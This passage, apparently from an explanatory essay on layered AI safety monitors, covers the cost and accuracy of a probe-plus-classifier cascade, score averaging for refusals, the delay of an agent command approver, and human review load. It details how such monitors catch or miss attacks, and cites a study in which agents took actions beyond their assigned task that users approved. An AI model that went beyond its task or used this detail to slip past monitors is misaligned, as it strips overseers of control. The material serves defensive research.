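In the intermediate cascade, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and escalated around 10% of traffic. The average cost was therefore about 0.43 times that of running the second classifier on everything, and most of it came from the first classifier. Newer models and a more efficient system cut the cost by a further factor of about three, so the cascade accounts for only part of the reduction from 150 to 27.8.

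Replacing the first classifier with the probe removed nearly all of the computation needed for the first check. Average computation fell to about 0.055 times that of the second classifier, an eighth of its previous level, and the whole system now needs about one-fortieth of the computation of the single classifier. Because the first check uses so little, total computation is almost proportional to the share of traffic escalated, so a threshold that escalated twice as much traffic would nearly double it.

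The probe also makes different errors from the second classifier. When Cunningham and colleagues compared how three monitors ranked recorded attacks, the second classifier's ranking was closer to another external classifier's than to the probe's, although all three had learned from the same kind of data. Averaging the second classifier's scores with the probe's caught more attacks than averaging them with the other external classifier's. The researchers chose the weights for these averages on the same attacks they used for the test, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, but equal weights did almost as well.

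The final cascade uses this by keeping the probe's score after an escalation. It averages the two scores, giving the probe's a weight of 55% and the second classifier's 45%. Suppose the system refuses when the weighted average is above 0, and the second classifier gives an exchange a score of −1. If the probe's score is 3, the average is 1.2 and the system refuses. If the probe's score is 0.5, the average is slightly below 0 and the answer goes through. A cascade that required two separate alarms would let the answer through in both cases.

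### Delay, money and human reviewers

Caper's approver takes a median of 3.2 seconds per command, and the sandbox adds about half a second if the approver allows it. A typical task has about ten checks, so the agent waits roughly 40 seconds in total. The checks cost about 1.4 cents per task, more than twice as much as the agent's own work. Most of the delay and cost comes from the approver model, since the same approver without the sandbox evidence is nearly as slow and only slightly cheaper.

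Such delays are acceptable for an agent that works overnight, but an emergency brake can't wait three seconds for a second check. A vehicle could instead respond to the first alarm with something mild, such as easing the throttle, and brake hard only if a second sensor also detects the hazard.

The number of first-stage alarms matters more when a person does the second check. Auto mode's first stage would flag about 860 of the 10,000 commands in the earlier example. At a minute each, a reviewer would need more than 14 hours to find nine dangerous ones. Auto mode's second stage would reduce the 860 to about 48, which the reviewer could check in less than an hour.

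The reviewer's misses also reduce the combined recall. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds wrote rules for when an agent should ask them first. The participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 allowed actions that went beyond the assigned task.
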